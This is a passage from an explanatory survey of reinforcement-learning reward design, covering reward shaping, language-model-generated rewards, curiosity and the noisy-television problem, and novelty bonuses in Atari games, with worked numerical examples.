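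However, it learned much more slowly than with the shaped reward. OpenAI ran the test at small scale, so it didn't show whether the agent would eventually have caught up. Learning from sparse rewards is also easier in Dota 2 than in the 20-choice lock. When a program plays against itself, one side wins every finished game, so even a beginner gets wins to learn from.

Shaping also had drawbacks. While repairing a failed change to the network, a team member found that setting 128 of its learned numbers to zero made the agent win about 55% of games against the unchanged version. The shaped reward stayed about the same, which Berner and colleagues believe is why training had not found the improvement. They added the penalty for leaving an assigned part of the map because early agents moved around as a group of five, winning fights but giving up resources elsewhere. In a later test, removing the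 penalty made little difference.

OpenAI never established which of the 21 rewards were necessary. Training took ten months and was too expensive to repeat with each reward removed in turn. Berner and colleagues report only that their initial choice "worked fairly well" and that they made small changes when the game changed. They could accept this uncertainty because they measured winning separately. The program beat the champions 2–0 and won 99.4% of 7,257 public games.

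### Why a running robot needs so many rewards

A legged robot can receive a task reward at every time step for moving at the speed its operator commands, so the reward doesn't have to be sparse. But this reward leaves out most of what an engineer wants from a gait, including avoiding falls, limiting strain on the motors and keeping the joints within their limits.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) began with eight such terms for a simulated MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot. The agent controlled ten leg joints and could earn up to 10 points per step for matching the commanded speed and up to 5 for matching the commanded rate of turning. It lost points for large motor torques, jerky commands, and approaching the limits of its motors and joints. It lost 100 points if it toppled, hit itself, or moved or spun too fast, any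 of which ended the attempt.

With these terms alone, the robot learned to run, but with its legs turned inward. The researchers think this stance made it steadier from side to side, which helped it avoid ending its attempts early in training. The habit persisted, and later the robot often failed in fast turns. The benchmark also included three terms common in work on humanoid robots, which rewarded an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres, and straight, symmetrical legs. Agents trained with the three terms didn't turn their legs inward.

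An extra term can thus correct a fault that the others allow, which is one reason for a long list. But while a penalty for motor torque expresses something the engineer wants, the height of 0.6 metres is only a hint about how to run well. The engineer would presumably be content if the robot ran better at 0.64 metres, but when the hint is an ordinary reward, the robot earns more at every step for staying at 0.6 metres.

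### Potential-based and direct rewards compared

Jeon and colleagues tested whether potential-based shaping would keep agents from treating the hints as goals. One set of agents received only the eight basic terms. A second set also received the three hints as direct rewards, so good posture earned points at every step. A third set received the hints as potentials, so agents earned points when their posture improved and lost points when it got worse. They trained ten agents of each kind and scored them all on only the eight basic terms.

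All three groups reached similar performance within 1,000 rounds of training, though the agents with potentials reached a slightly better final performance, slightly sooner. Their results also varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct rewards and 2.025 for the basic terms alone. Agents with direct rewards ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly on the target, while agents with potentials ran at 0.639 metres.

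The larger difference appeared when the researchers varied the weight of one hint at a time, from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times it. Increasing the weight of a direct reward made the agents sacrifice the basic terms to collect the hint. Rewarding an upright torso did the most harm, because a running body leans and sways. With potentials, performance changed much less across the range. The main benefit of potentials in this benchmark was therefore robustness to tuning, and they could save an engineer time adjusting weights even if training were no faster.

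The guarantee for potential-based shaping did not strictly apply to these agents, because the shaping reward used γ = 1 while their returns used γ = 0.99. The researchers chose 1 because they found that training was unstable with 0.99 in the shaping reward. At 100 decisions per second, posture changes so little from one step to the next that a discount of 0.99 can outweigh an improvement. If a potential rises from 0.900 to 0.905, the shaping reward is 0.99 × 0.905 − 0.900, or about −0.004, so the agent is penalized for improving.

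Setting γ to 1 in the shaping reward removes that penalty but leaves a remainder in the sum:

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(Φ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(Φ₃ − Φ₂) + … = −Φ₀ + (1 − γ)(Φ₁ + γΦ₂ + γ²Φ₃ + …)

The last part directly rewards good posture at 1 − γ, or one hundredth, of the original weight. The hint can therefore still change the best policy, but only weakly. This may partly explain why the agents tolerated such large changes in weight. Even when the hint's weight is ten times the tuned value, the direct reward for posture has only a tenth of the tuned weight.

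### The case against trial and error

Jeon and colleagues tuned their weights until the robot ran reasonably well, which is how most designers work. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes how researchers designed the rewards in earlier papers on self-driving cars. Eight teams explained their process when asked, and all of them had used trial and error. Only one of the ten papers that the study examined closely had fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode.

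Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied how this practice affects rewards. They surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error. In computational experiments and a controlled study of experts designing rewards, they found that designers can overfit a reward to one learning algorithm and its settings, such as the learning rate. A designer repeatedly trains an agent, watches it and changes the reward, always with the same algorithm, so the final reward may compensate for that algorithm's weaknesses and work badly with another.

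The experts also tended to write rewards that specified the wrong task. They assigned points according to how good they judged each action to be in each state, but an agent maximises the sum of its rewards. Suppose a designer gives a robot 1 point for each step it spends beside a cup and 10 points for picking the cup up, which ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, standing beside the cup forever returns 100 points and picking it up at once returns 10, even though the rewards sensibly rank holding the cup above standing beside it for a single step.

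Practitioners accept these risks because the alternative is often an agent that doesn't learn within their budget. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that the true measure of success is often sparse and hard to learn from, and OpenAI's experiment with wins and losses shows how much experience that learning can take. A bad reward is also fairly easy to recover from in simulation, where the designer can watch the robot do something foolish, discard the policy and train another. But someone has to notice the fault, which is easy when a bicycle goes in circles and harder when an agent performs the task fairly well but not as well as it could.

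A designer can also look for faults in the reward before training. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric that compares how a person ranks different behaviours with how the reward ranks them. For example, a designer may rank a bicycle ride that reaches the goal above one that circles, but Randløv and Alstrøm's first reward ranks the circling ride higher if it is long enough. The metric can mislead if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they really think.

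### Language models that write reward code

Eureka, a system from NVIDIA and three universities, hands the trial and error to a large language model, a program trained on text that can also write code. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the source code of the simulator, without the part that computes the reward. The process then ran as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 different reward functions as computer code.
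2. For each one that runs, the system trains an agent by reinforcement learning and scores it with a fitness function, a separate measure of success at the task.
3. The system takes the reward with the highest score and summarises its training in text, listing the fitness score and the value of each part of the reward at several points.
4. GPT-4 reads this summary and writes 16 revised versions, and the cycle repeats.

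Writing 16 reward functions in each round makes it unlikely that none will work. If half of all reward functions failed to run, all 16 would fail in only one round in 65,536. The researchers used five rounds per search and five searches per task, so the system could write 400 reward functions for a single task. They relied on a simulator that trains agents up to a thousand times faster than older ones.

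The language model uses the text summary to decide which part of a reward to change. If one part hardly varies during training, for example, the agent isn't learning from it, and the model can rescale or replace it. On nine of the tasks, giving GPT-4 only the fitness scores reduced the average result by 28.6%.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot and compared its rewards with those written by the researchers who created the tasks. They report that Eureka outperformed the human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to count ties as wins, since in their detailed results Eureka matched or exceeded the human rewards on 24 of the 29 tasks (all nine in one group and 15 of 20 in another). The comparison favoured the humans in one respect, because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for their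 rewards.

Eureka also trained a simulated hand to spin a pen repeatedly. The agent first learned to turn the pen to random positions and then practised the spinning sequence with the same reward. Agents trained in only one of these stages couldn't complete a single cycle.

Many of Eureka's rewards had little in common with the human ones, and a few tended to go down when the human reward went up, yet produced better results. Starting the search from a human reward gave better results than either the human reward or Eureka's own on every task the researchers tried. They suggest that people generally know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them into a reward.

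Reward code that performs well can still contain odd formulas. One reward printed in the paper, for turning an object in a robot's hand, includes a penalty for spinning the object too fast, but as written, the penalty is largest just above the speed limit and shrinks towards zero as the object spins faster. The loop selects rewards by their results and doesn't check whether a formula does what its name suggests.

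Booth and colleagues' first objection also applies to Eureka. It tests every candidate reward by training an agent with the same algorithm and settings, so the search may fit the reward to them even more closely than a person would. A person must still supply the fitness function, and any mistake in it carries over to the result. The researchers showed this with a simulated humanoid learning to run. When they replaced the automatic summary with a person's written comments, the new agent ran slightly slower but more steadily. A large majority of 20 people who watched videos of both agents preferred it to the one trained with the best automatic reward.

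Later systems also generate and test rewards, but they search differently. *ROOT* (2026), which searches for rewards that produce user-specified behaviours, cites several of them. REvolve uses human feedback to guide the evolution of the reward code. R* (2025) splits the search into two parts, developing the reward's structure and aligning its numerical parameters. ORSO selects among candidate rewards while the policy is still learning, and RF-Agent organises the candidates as a tree. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) also cites REvolve and RF-Agent, and a method in which the reward and the policy evolve together.

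Writing code is one of several ways a model can supply rewards. Klissarov and colleagues compared some of these in 2025, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) summarises the results. Reward code matched the task fairly well but needed a suitable symbolic description of the environment. Asking a model for a numerical score failed in more complex environments. The best approach was to ask the model which of two situations was better and learn a reward from its answers, although these rewards were still noisy and sometimes encouraged unwanted behaviour.

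### Potentials from a vision-language model

Müller and Kudenko also learn from such comparisons, but they use the result as a potential. Their method, VLM-PBRS, uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. A person supplies only a short description of the goal, such as opening a drawer. The agent first explores without help while the system collects images. The system then picks random pairs of these images, and the model labels which image in each pair is closer to the goal, or that there is no difference.

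From these answers a neural network learns to give each image a score r. It treats the probability that image i beats image j as

e^(rᵢ) / (e^(rᵢ) + e^(rⱼ))

so an image with a score of 2 should beat one with a score of 1 about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the model's answers. The potential of a state is then

Φ(s) = 0.9 / (1 + e^(−r))

or zero if the episode has ended. The two images in the example have potentials of about 0.79 and 0.66, and an agent that moves from the worse to the better one earns about 0.13 with γ = 0.99. The potential always stays below 0.9 because reaching the goal earns 1, and the researchers wanted the total reward at the goal to remain positive. As the agent reaches new situations, the system asks for more comparisons, updates the potential and recomputes the shaping rewards in the replay buffer.

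A mistaken potential does less harm than a mistaken reward because the agent can benefit from the mistake only once. Suppose the model wrongly gives a score of 3 to an image of the robot's hand hovering near the drawer and a score of 1 to an image of the open drawer. The task reward is 1 for each step with the drawer open. If the agent also receives the scores as direct rewards, it earns 3 per step for hovering and 2 per step for keeping the drawer open, so the best policy never opens the drawer. If the scores are potentials, the agent gains from moving its hand near the drawer but not from keeping it there. Opening the drawer remains the best policy, although the agent has to accept an immediate loss to discover this.

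Müller and Kudenko compared the two approaches on simulated robot arms, with five training runs for each method. For the direct version, they used RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that learns a reward from the same kind of comparisons, and added the task reward to it. On two of the five main tasks, opening a window and opening a microwave, this improved on the task reward alone about as much as the potential did. On the other three, it interfered with learning a good policy. The potential improved on the task reward in all five, though more slowly and less reliably in a cluttered kitchen scene. On the button-pressing task, it led to the best policy faster than a hand-designed dense reward.

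This happened even though the model's answers were often wrong. The researchers used small models that run on a single graphics processor. On the button task, the model's answers were right 59% of the time, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the same side. On all four tasks in one of the two simulators, the model chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons, regardless of what the images showed. Its answers were no better than chance for opening a door or a drawer. On those two tasks the potential helped only slightly, but performance didn't fall below that of the task reward alone.

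To isolate the effect of wrong answers, the researchers replaced the model with a program that gave the right answer with a fixed probability. They trained 20 agents at each probability on the door task. Learning became faster once at least 60% of the answers were correct. When most were wrong, the agents at first did worse than those with no shaping, since the potential was leading them away from the goal. Even with every answer wrong, they eventually learned the task and did better than the unshaped agents. The researchers suspect that the misleading potential still made the agents explore more widely. The guarantee doesn't cover this benefit, and on a harder task a bad potential could keep the agent from reaching the goal even once during training.

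## Curiosity in Super Mario and the noisy television problem

Prediction-error curiosity rewards an agent for errors in its own predictions and doesn't need anyone to judge the agent's progress. Agents have learned to play parts of Super Mario Bros. this way without any reward from the game. But an agent rewarded for its errors may also spend its time watching something that no one could predict.

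### Rewarding errors, then rewarding improvement

Schmidhuber (1991) proposed this kind of reward in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*. His agent had a controller, which chose actions, and a world model, which predicted the next input from the current input and the action. The controller earned reward when the prediction was wrong, so it learned to bring about situations that the model predicted badly. As the model learned from those situations, its predictions improved and the reward there shrank. Schmidhuber used the word "boredom" for the way the controller then turned to parts of the environment that the model still predicted badly.

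*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) pointed out a flaw in rewarding a controller for its model's errors. If part of the environment is random, the model keeps making errors there, and the controller keeps earning reward even though the model has nothing left to learn. The paper proposed rewarding the model's improvement instead. A second network, the confidence module, learned how large an error to expect from the model in each situation. At each step the controller earned a reward equal to the drop in this expected error.

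Schmidhuber tested the method in a two-dimensional world with 100 states. The world's reactions were partly random and partly predictable. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration, because the agent concentrated on states where the model could still improve. The paper reports no comparison with the earlier reward for errors, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from rewarding improvement.

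In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) illustrates the difference between rewarding improvement and rewarding errors with a world of red and blue boxes. Each red box contains a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box contains white noise. An agent rewarded for improvement needs only the simple policy of opening the next unopened red box. An agent rewarded for errors would do better to keep looking at the noise.

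### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Video games are harder to predict than a world of 100 states, because the input is an image and much of the image may have nothing to do with the agent. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. A model that predicts every pixel keeps getting the leaves wrong, so the agent keeps earning reward for watching them.

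Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module, or ICM, predicts a summary of the image instead. It works as follows:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the image of state s into a list of 288 numbers called features, written φ(s).
2. An inverse model receives the features of two successive states and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training adjusts both the inverse model and the encoder to make these guesses more accurate.
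3. A forward model receives the current features and the action, and predicts the next features.
4. The agent's curiosity reward is the forward model's error, (η/2) × ‖predicted φ(s′) − actual φ(s′)‖², where η sets the scale.

The double bars stand for the length of the difference, so the squared length is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual features. With two features, a prediction of (0.2, 0.9) and an actual result of (0.5, 0.5) give squared differences of 0.09 and 0.16. For η = 1, the reward is half their sum, or 0.125.

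The encoder learns features that help the inverse model predict the agent's action. The leaves don't help with this prediction, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent them. The inverse model also keeps the encoder from giving every image the same features, which would reduce the forward model's error to zero but make it impossible for the inverse model to distinguish one action from another.

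### Results in Doom and Super Mario

Pathak and colleagues first tested ICM in VizDoom, a research version of the game Doom. The agent had to find a vest in a map of nine rooms and earned a reward of 1 if it reached the vest within 2,100 steps. It could move forward, left or right, or do nothing. The researchers made the task harder by starting the agent further from the vest.

A3C, a standard learning algorithm, never solved the task alone from a room 270 steps from the vest, but it succeeded every time with curiosity added to the task reward. From a room 350 steps away, A3C with curiosity reached a perfect score in 66% of runs, apparently two of the three the researchers ran. A version that predicted pixels instead of features solved the 270-step task but never the 350-step one.

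When white noise covered 40% of the image, ICM still achieved a perfect score on the 270-step task, while the pixel version did much worse. In another test, the researchers replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers and no agent reached the vest, so the benefit didn't come merely from adding variation to the reward.

They also trained agents without any task reward. In Doom, these agents learned to walk along corridors instead of getting stuck against walls, and often crossed the whole map. In Super Mario Bros., they trained the agent with curiosity alone, so there is no comparison with an agent that also earned the game's rewards. The agent learned to get through more than 30% of the first level and to kill or dodge enemies. The researchers suggest that it learned to deal with enemies because dying cut it off from new parts of the game.

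A pit 38% of the way through the level stopped the agent. Crossing it required a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, and a failed attempt killed the character. The pit resembles the combination lock because the agent sees nothing new on the other side until it gets the whole sequence right, so curiosity about what lies there can't help it get across.

The agent's training on Level 1 partly transferred to other levels. On Level 3 it covered an average distance of 319 without further training, compared with 12 for an agent trained only on that level. But when it continued training on Level 3 with curiosity alone, its average fell to 97.5. It couldn't get past a difficult point and had already learned to predict everything before it, so it earned almost no reward and its policy slowly deteriorated. On Level 2 the agent first covered only 32, possibly because the level is dark and looks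 different, but it reached 466 after more training. In Doom, agents that trained with curiosity on one map and then trained on another with the task reward added learned faster than agents that started from scratch.

### Why game scores rose without being rewarded

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested curiosity without task reward in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated physics tasks, two-player Pong and two mazes. The researchers recorded the game scores but didn't use them in training.

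They also hid the end of each episode from the learning algorithm, because it can reveal what the designer wants. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, a reward of 1 for every step spent alive is enough to produce a high score. With the signal hidden, dying only returned the agent to the start of the game. Agents still learned to avoid dying, because they had seen the start many times and could predict it well, so it gave them little curiosity reward.

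Agents with features from an inverse model, as in ICM, scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. Agents with features from an encoder with fixed random weights did so in 70%. The inverse-model features did better than the random ones in 55% of games. Predicting raw pixels worked badly throughout. Random play is a weak baseline, but in some games the curiosity-driven agents' scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score itself.

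In Breakout, a curious agent can raise its score without being rewarded for points. Each brick the ball hits disappears and adds to the score. As more bricks disappear, the pattern of those left becomes more complicated and harder to predict, so the agent earns more curiosity reward. Losing all its lives restores the original, familiar wall. The agent therefore has reason to hit bricks and stay alive.

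Burda and colleagues suggest that this alignment is common because designers arrange games so that players who make progress keep seeing new things. An agent that looks for new things therefore tends to make progress. The alignment failed in some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, where curious agents could do worse than random play. In Pong, curious agents that controlled both paddles and got no reward for winning points learned to keep the ball in play for longer and longer, until the rallies broke the emulator.

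More computing power also helped the agent explore Super Mario Bros. When it trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once instead of 128, it discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Progress was measured by the number of training updates, so the result doesn't show that the agent learned efficiently from its experience.

An agent with a curiosity reward still needs a task reward to direct it toward a particular task. In a nine-room maze with a reward of 1 at the goal, agents that had only this reward never found the goal. Agents that also had a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. In a small test on five Atari games with sparse rewards, adding curiosity improved the score in four.

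### The noisy television

Random events had caused no visible trouble in the games, so Burda and colleagues built a maze to test the effect of randomness. They put a television in it and gave the agent an action that switched to a random channel. The television drastically slowed learning with both kinds of features, though some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

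As a simpler example, suppose the agent can either toss a fair coin or press a switch that always turns on a lamp. Its model predicts the probability of heads or of light, and the curiosity reward is the squared error of this prediction. The model initially predicts 0.5 for both.

The coin's outcome is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so a forecast of 0.5 has an error of 0.5² = 0.25 on every toss. No other forecast does better on average, since a forecast of p has an average error of 0.25 + (p − 0.5)². The agent therefore keeps receiving a curiosity reward of 0.25 per toss forever, even though its model has nothing more to learn about the coin.

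The lamp also gives a reward of 0.25 at first. If the model closes a tenth of the gap between its forecast and the result after each press, the squared error, and so the reward, shrinks to 0.81 times its previous size. The reward is about 0.03 after ten presses and 0.004 after twenty. Even if the agent pressed the switch forever, the lamp's rewards would total only about 1.32, which the coin's total exceeds on the sixth toss.

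A task reward may not be enough to draw the agent away from the coin. With γ = 0.99, tossing it forever gives a discounted curiosity return of 0.25 / 0.01 = 25. If the curiosity reward has weight β = 0.1, this contributes 2.5, more than a task reward of 1 for reaching a goal that ends the episode, so the best policy is to keep tossing the coin. Going to the goal could be better only if β were below 0.04.

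Burda and colleagues note that the noisy television problem doesn't require true randomness. An event that follows a fixed rule can still be unpredictable to the agent if the agent's model is too simple, its learning algorithm is poor, or it can't observe what causes the event.

ICM had ignored white noise in Doom, where the agent's actions didn't affect the noise, but in the maze the agent controlled the television's channel. To recognise that the agent has just switched channels, the inverse model needs features that distinguish one picture from another, and the forward model can't predict which picture will come next. These features therefore help with distractions the agent can't affect, such as leaves in the wind, but not with a television it controls. Burda and colleagues point out that inverse-model features may also leave out important things that the agent can't immediately affect.

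### Measuring what the agent can still learn

Learning progress, the reward for improvement that Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, gives no reward for the coin, because a model that keeps forecasting 0.5 doesn't improve. The lamp gives a reward of 0.0475 on the first press, as the error falls from 0.25 to 0.2025, and 0.25 in total as the error falls to zero. These rewards telescope, much like those in potential-based shaping, so without discounting their total can't exceed the initial error.

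Learning progress is hard to measure. Suppose a fair coin comes up heads and the model raises its forecast of heads from 0.5 to 0.55. On that toss, the new forecast has a squared error of 0.2025 instead of 0.25, which looks like progress. But over many tosses its average error is 0.2525, so the model has become slightly worse. Schmidhuber's 2010 theory avoids this mistake by testing the old and new models on the agent's whole history, but that takes longer as the history grows. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no computationally feasible way of measuring learning progress was known.

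*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) offers a method for larger environments, in which the reward is the error expected of the model's previous version minus the current model's error. It tests this reward on noisy images of handwritten digits and noisy Atari games. One earlier method in its comparison predicts how much of the error comes from noise and subtracts that amount, so for a fair coin the reward would be 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Another trains several models and rewards differences between their predictions. The predictions differ for something the models haven't learned yet, but once they all forecast 0.5 for the coin, the reward disappears.

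Information gain rewards a change in the agent's beliefs about how the world works. Suppose the agent thinks a switch is equally likely to be connected to a lamp or not. The first press shows whether it is connected and earns 1 bit of information, and further presses earn nothing. Tossing a coin that the agent knows to be fair also earns nothing, because the result doesn't change any belief about the coin.

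An agent with a large neural network can only approximate such beliefs. VIME, a method that rewards information gain, averaged 46.1% on the 270-step Doom task, compared with 100% for ICM. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the curiosity reward, because VIME was run on top of a different algorithm, TRPO, which scored 26% alone, and its results came from another research group.

Prediction error remains in use because it is simple and many test environments contain little troublesome noise. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) uses the same prediction error to train its world model and to reward the agent. It outperformed ICM and random network distillation, a novelty bonus, on the ten Atari games hardest to explore.

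### An alarm that may never ring

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) ask what an agent would find out if it maximised each kind of intrinsic reward perfectly. Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. In inspection mode, the machine immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and its display then goes dark. In play mode, the machine doesn't reveal this, but its display stays on and responds to the agent's buttons with digits and colours. The agent can hear the alarm in either mode.

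The agent can learn nothing more from the display, because it has already found that its buttons set the digit and that the colour is random, like the toss of a fair coin.

To compare two policies, the researchers ask whether the record from one could be used to imitate the other's. An agent that inspected the machine can imitate the record of one that played. It copies the alarm readings from its own record and generates the display readings from the known rule, tossing coins for the colours. An agent that played can't imitate the answer given by inspection, because the alarm may still ring later, however long it has been silent. The inspecting policy therefore acquires strictly more evidence.

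Several common rewards nevertheless favour play:

- The researchers tested a bonus for rarely seen observations, based on visit counts. When the agent's total is counted over at least 64 steps, every best policy chooses play, because the active display shows a greater variety of observations.
- A reward for surprise pays for the random colour, which is worth 1 bit each time the display changes, for as long as the machine runs. Play is the best choice for every discount factor between 0 and 1.
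- Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it observes later. The buttons control one of two digits, which is worth 1 bit while the display is on. Inspection turns the display off and so loses this reward.

Empowerment fails here because it rewards the agent for keeping control of a digit that gives no information about the alarm. Unlike surprise, it gives no reward for the random colours.

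The researchers also examined four rewards for changes in belief. With any discount factor between 0 and 1, all four favour inspection. They differ in another example, where the agent can either learn four unknown bits at once or learn only three of them, one at a time. The 16 possible worlds are equally likely at first. The table shows the total reward without discounting. Each formula is summed over all 16 worlds, where q is the agent's old belief in a world and p is its new one.

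| Reward | Formula for each world | Four bits at once | Three bits in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | p log₂(p/q) | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | (p − q)² | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | (√p − √q)² | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute change | \|p − q\| | 1.88 | 3 |

The Hellinger and absolute rewards are higher for receiving three bits in turn, although that option reveals less. These rewards sum the sizes of the changes in belief, so the agent can get more reward by receiving the evidence in small pieces. For information gain and the Brier reward, the expected total depends only on the beliefs at the start and the end, so splitting the same evidence doesn't change it.

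Viteri and colleagues prove that every strict improvement in exploration increases both of these rewards if the number of possible worlds is finite, the agent initially gives each world a nonzero probability, and rewards are not discounted. The same holds for any reward whose total is the expected gain in a continuous, strictly convex score of the agent's beliefs. Strict convexity means roughly that the score rises on average whenever evidence changes the agent's beliefs.

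The alarm shows why the finite number matters, because it could ring after any of infinitely many delays. Without discounting, every policy earns the same total of 2 bits. An agent in play mode eventually hears any alarm that rings, and after a long silence it becomes almost certain that the alarm will never ring. On average, its uncertainty disappears over time, even though it can never rule out a later alarm. With discounting, inspection is better because it provides information earlier.

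The researchers also construct a score that rises with every strict improvement in any set of possible worlds, even an infinite set, but no algorithm can calculate it in general. In a small planning study, a simplified version led to better evidence than the Brier reward in 18 of 22 sets of worlds, but there were no wins over Brier in an earlier benchmark. The proofs assume that an agent has already found the best policy for its reward, which is often the hard part in practice.

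### Curiosity in a robot that follows commands

In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) tested a form of information gain on simulated robots. The study, from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, later appeared in Science Advances. Each robot resembled a small truck crane and received commands such as "push red cube". A command combined one of six verbs, six colours and five objects, making 180 possible commands. The researchers trained the robots on 60 of these and tested them on the other 120.

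The robots earned a task reward for carrying out the command and an intrinsic reward for varied movement. Some also earned a curiosity reward, which measured how much each observation changed the belief of the robot's model about the current situation. When a robot achieved any of the possible goals, a voice named that goal, even if it wasn't the one in the command. In the version with the most curiosity, the curiosity reward also covered this voice.

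After 60,000 rounds of training, robots with full curiosity carried out 85.1% of the untrained commands, compared with 41% for robots without it. Herald Business reported this more than twofold gap, but the robots without curiosity kept improving and reached 80.8% after 120,000 rounds. Tinker and colleagues conclude that curiosity wasn't strictly necessary for this ability but made learning faster. Curiosity thus mainly improved sample efficiency, by roughly a factor of two.

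The size of the vocabulary also had a large effect. With four verbs, four colours and three objects, curious robots that trained on a third of the commands carried out only 29% of the others.

The study didn't include a noisy television, and its curiosity reward might not be immune to one. Each random picture could change the robot's belief about what is currently on the screen without the robot learning anything about how the world works. By contrast, the information gain that Viteri and colleagues analyse counts only changes in beliefs about which world the agent is in.

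### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared people with artificial agents in Crafter, a simple game similar to Minecraft. Players gather materials, make tools, find food and defend themselves, and each game has a new map. The researchers analysed the play of 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults. They showed participants what the buttons did, but gave them no goal or score, and let them play for up to 20 minutes.

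They also trained three kinds of agent for a million steps each. Two earned intrinsic rewards, one for reaching the boundary between familiar and new situations and the other for visiting varied situations. The third earned a task reward for staying alive and unlocking achievements such as making a tool. Adults explored better than both intrinsically motivated agents on every measure. The task-reward agent also outperformed the intrinsically motivated agents on most measures, and unlocked about as many achievements per game as the adults. Agents needed more than 100 times as many interactions as people to reach similar performance. Some of that gap may come from prior knowledge, since 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft.

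The researchers then calculated three quantities from the records of play:

- Entropy measures how varied the visited situations were. It is low when a player spends most of the time in a few situations, and high when the time is spread over many.
- Information gain measures how new the player's actions were in each situation, based on how often the player had already tried them.
- Empowerment measures how reliably different actions led to different results. Four actions with four distinct results give 2 bits, and four actions with the same result give none.

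Among both children and adults, players with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked more achievements, but information gain showed no such relation. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that players could raise their information gain by trying many different actions in every situation, even though most of those actions did nothing. Their formula gives a score of log(1 + N) to an action tried N times in one situation, so ten different useless actions tried once each score a total of 6.9, while one useful action repeated ten times scores 2.4.

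This is evidence against rewarding untried actions for their own sake, but not against rewarding information gain as Viteri and colleagues define it. If an agent already believed those actions would have no effect, it would learn little by trying them.

Entropy rose quickly at first, then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. The researchers therefore suggest that agents could begin with a reward for variety and later rely more on a reward for control. They didn't train an agent this way, and the correlations don't show that players were trying to increase either quantity. In the alarm environment, a reward for control can also lead an agent to keep a useless display running. In Crafter, though, players need control over materials and tools to unlock most of the achievements.

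The study also recorded what players said to themselves. Children who more often stated a goal, such as "I need to mine some stuff", unlocked more achievements per game, with a correlation of 0.8. Only ten children talked enough to be included in that analysis, which the researchers describe as exploratory.

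## Novelty bonuses and Montezuma's Revenge

A novelty bonus rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely encountered. Researchers have often tested such bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which early agents scored almost nothing. Agents' average scores have since passed those of human players, but the largest jump came from a method that uses no such bonus. Bonuses that helped in this game also often failed to help in others.

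### Why the first points are hard to get

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides a character through rooms full of traps. The first level has 24 rooms arranged in a pyramid. To leave the first room, the character must climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open one of two doors, as Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) describe in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*. The player earns the first points by picking up the key, and can lose a life by making a mistake on the way. Later rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player.

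DeepMind researchers published the deep Q-network (DQN) in 2015. It applies Q-learning to screen images and explores with ε-greedy. When Bellemare and colleagues ran it on Montezuma's Revenge, it averaged 0.02 points after 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames per second. An average human player scores 4,753 points.

Agents had to learn from rare rewards as well as find them. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent acting at random finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps. An agent usually acts once every four frames, so 200 million frames contain 50 million steps, enough for random play to find the key more than a hundred times. An agent that still scores nothing after 200 million frames has therefore failed to learn from finding the key. Some later algorithms reliably reached about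 2,500 points without any special exploration method.

### Optimism about unfamiliar states

The simplest novelty bonus counts visits. If the agent has been in state s N(s) times, the bonus is

β / √N(s)

With β = 1, a state the agent has seen 4 times gives a bonus of 0.5, and one it has seen 100 times gives 0.1.

The bonus uses a square root because the uncertainty of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so four times as many observations halve it. The bonus therefore raises the estimate for each state roughly to the top of the range consistent with the evidence so far. These optimistic estimates work like high initial estimates in Q-learning. When an option turns out worse than estimated, its estimate falls and the agent tries another.

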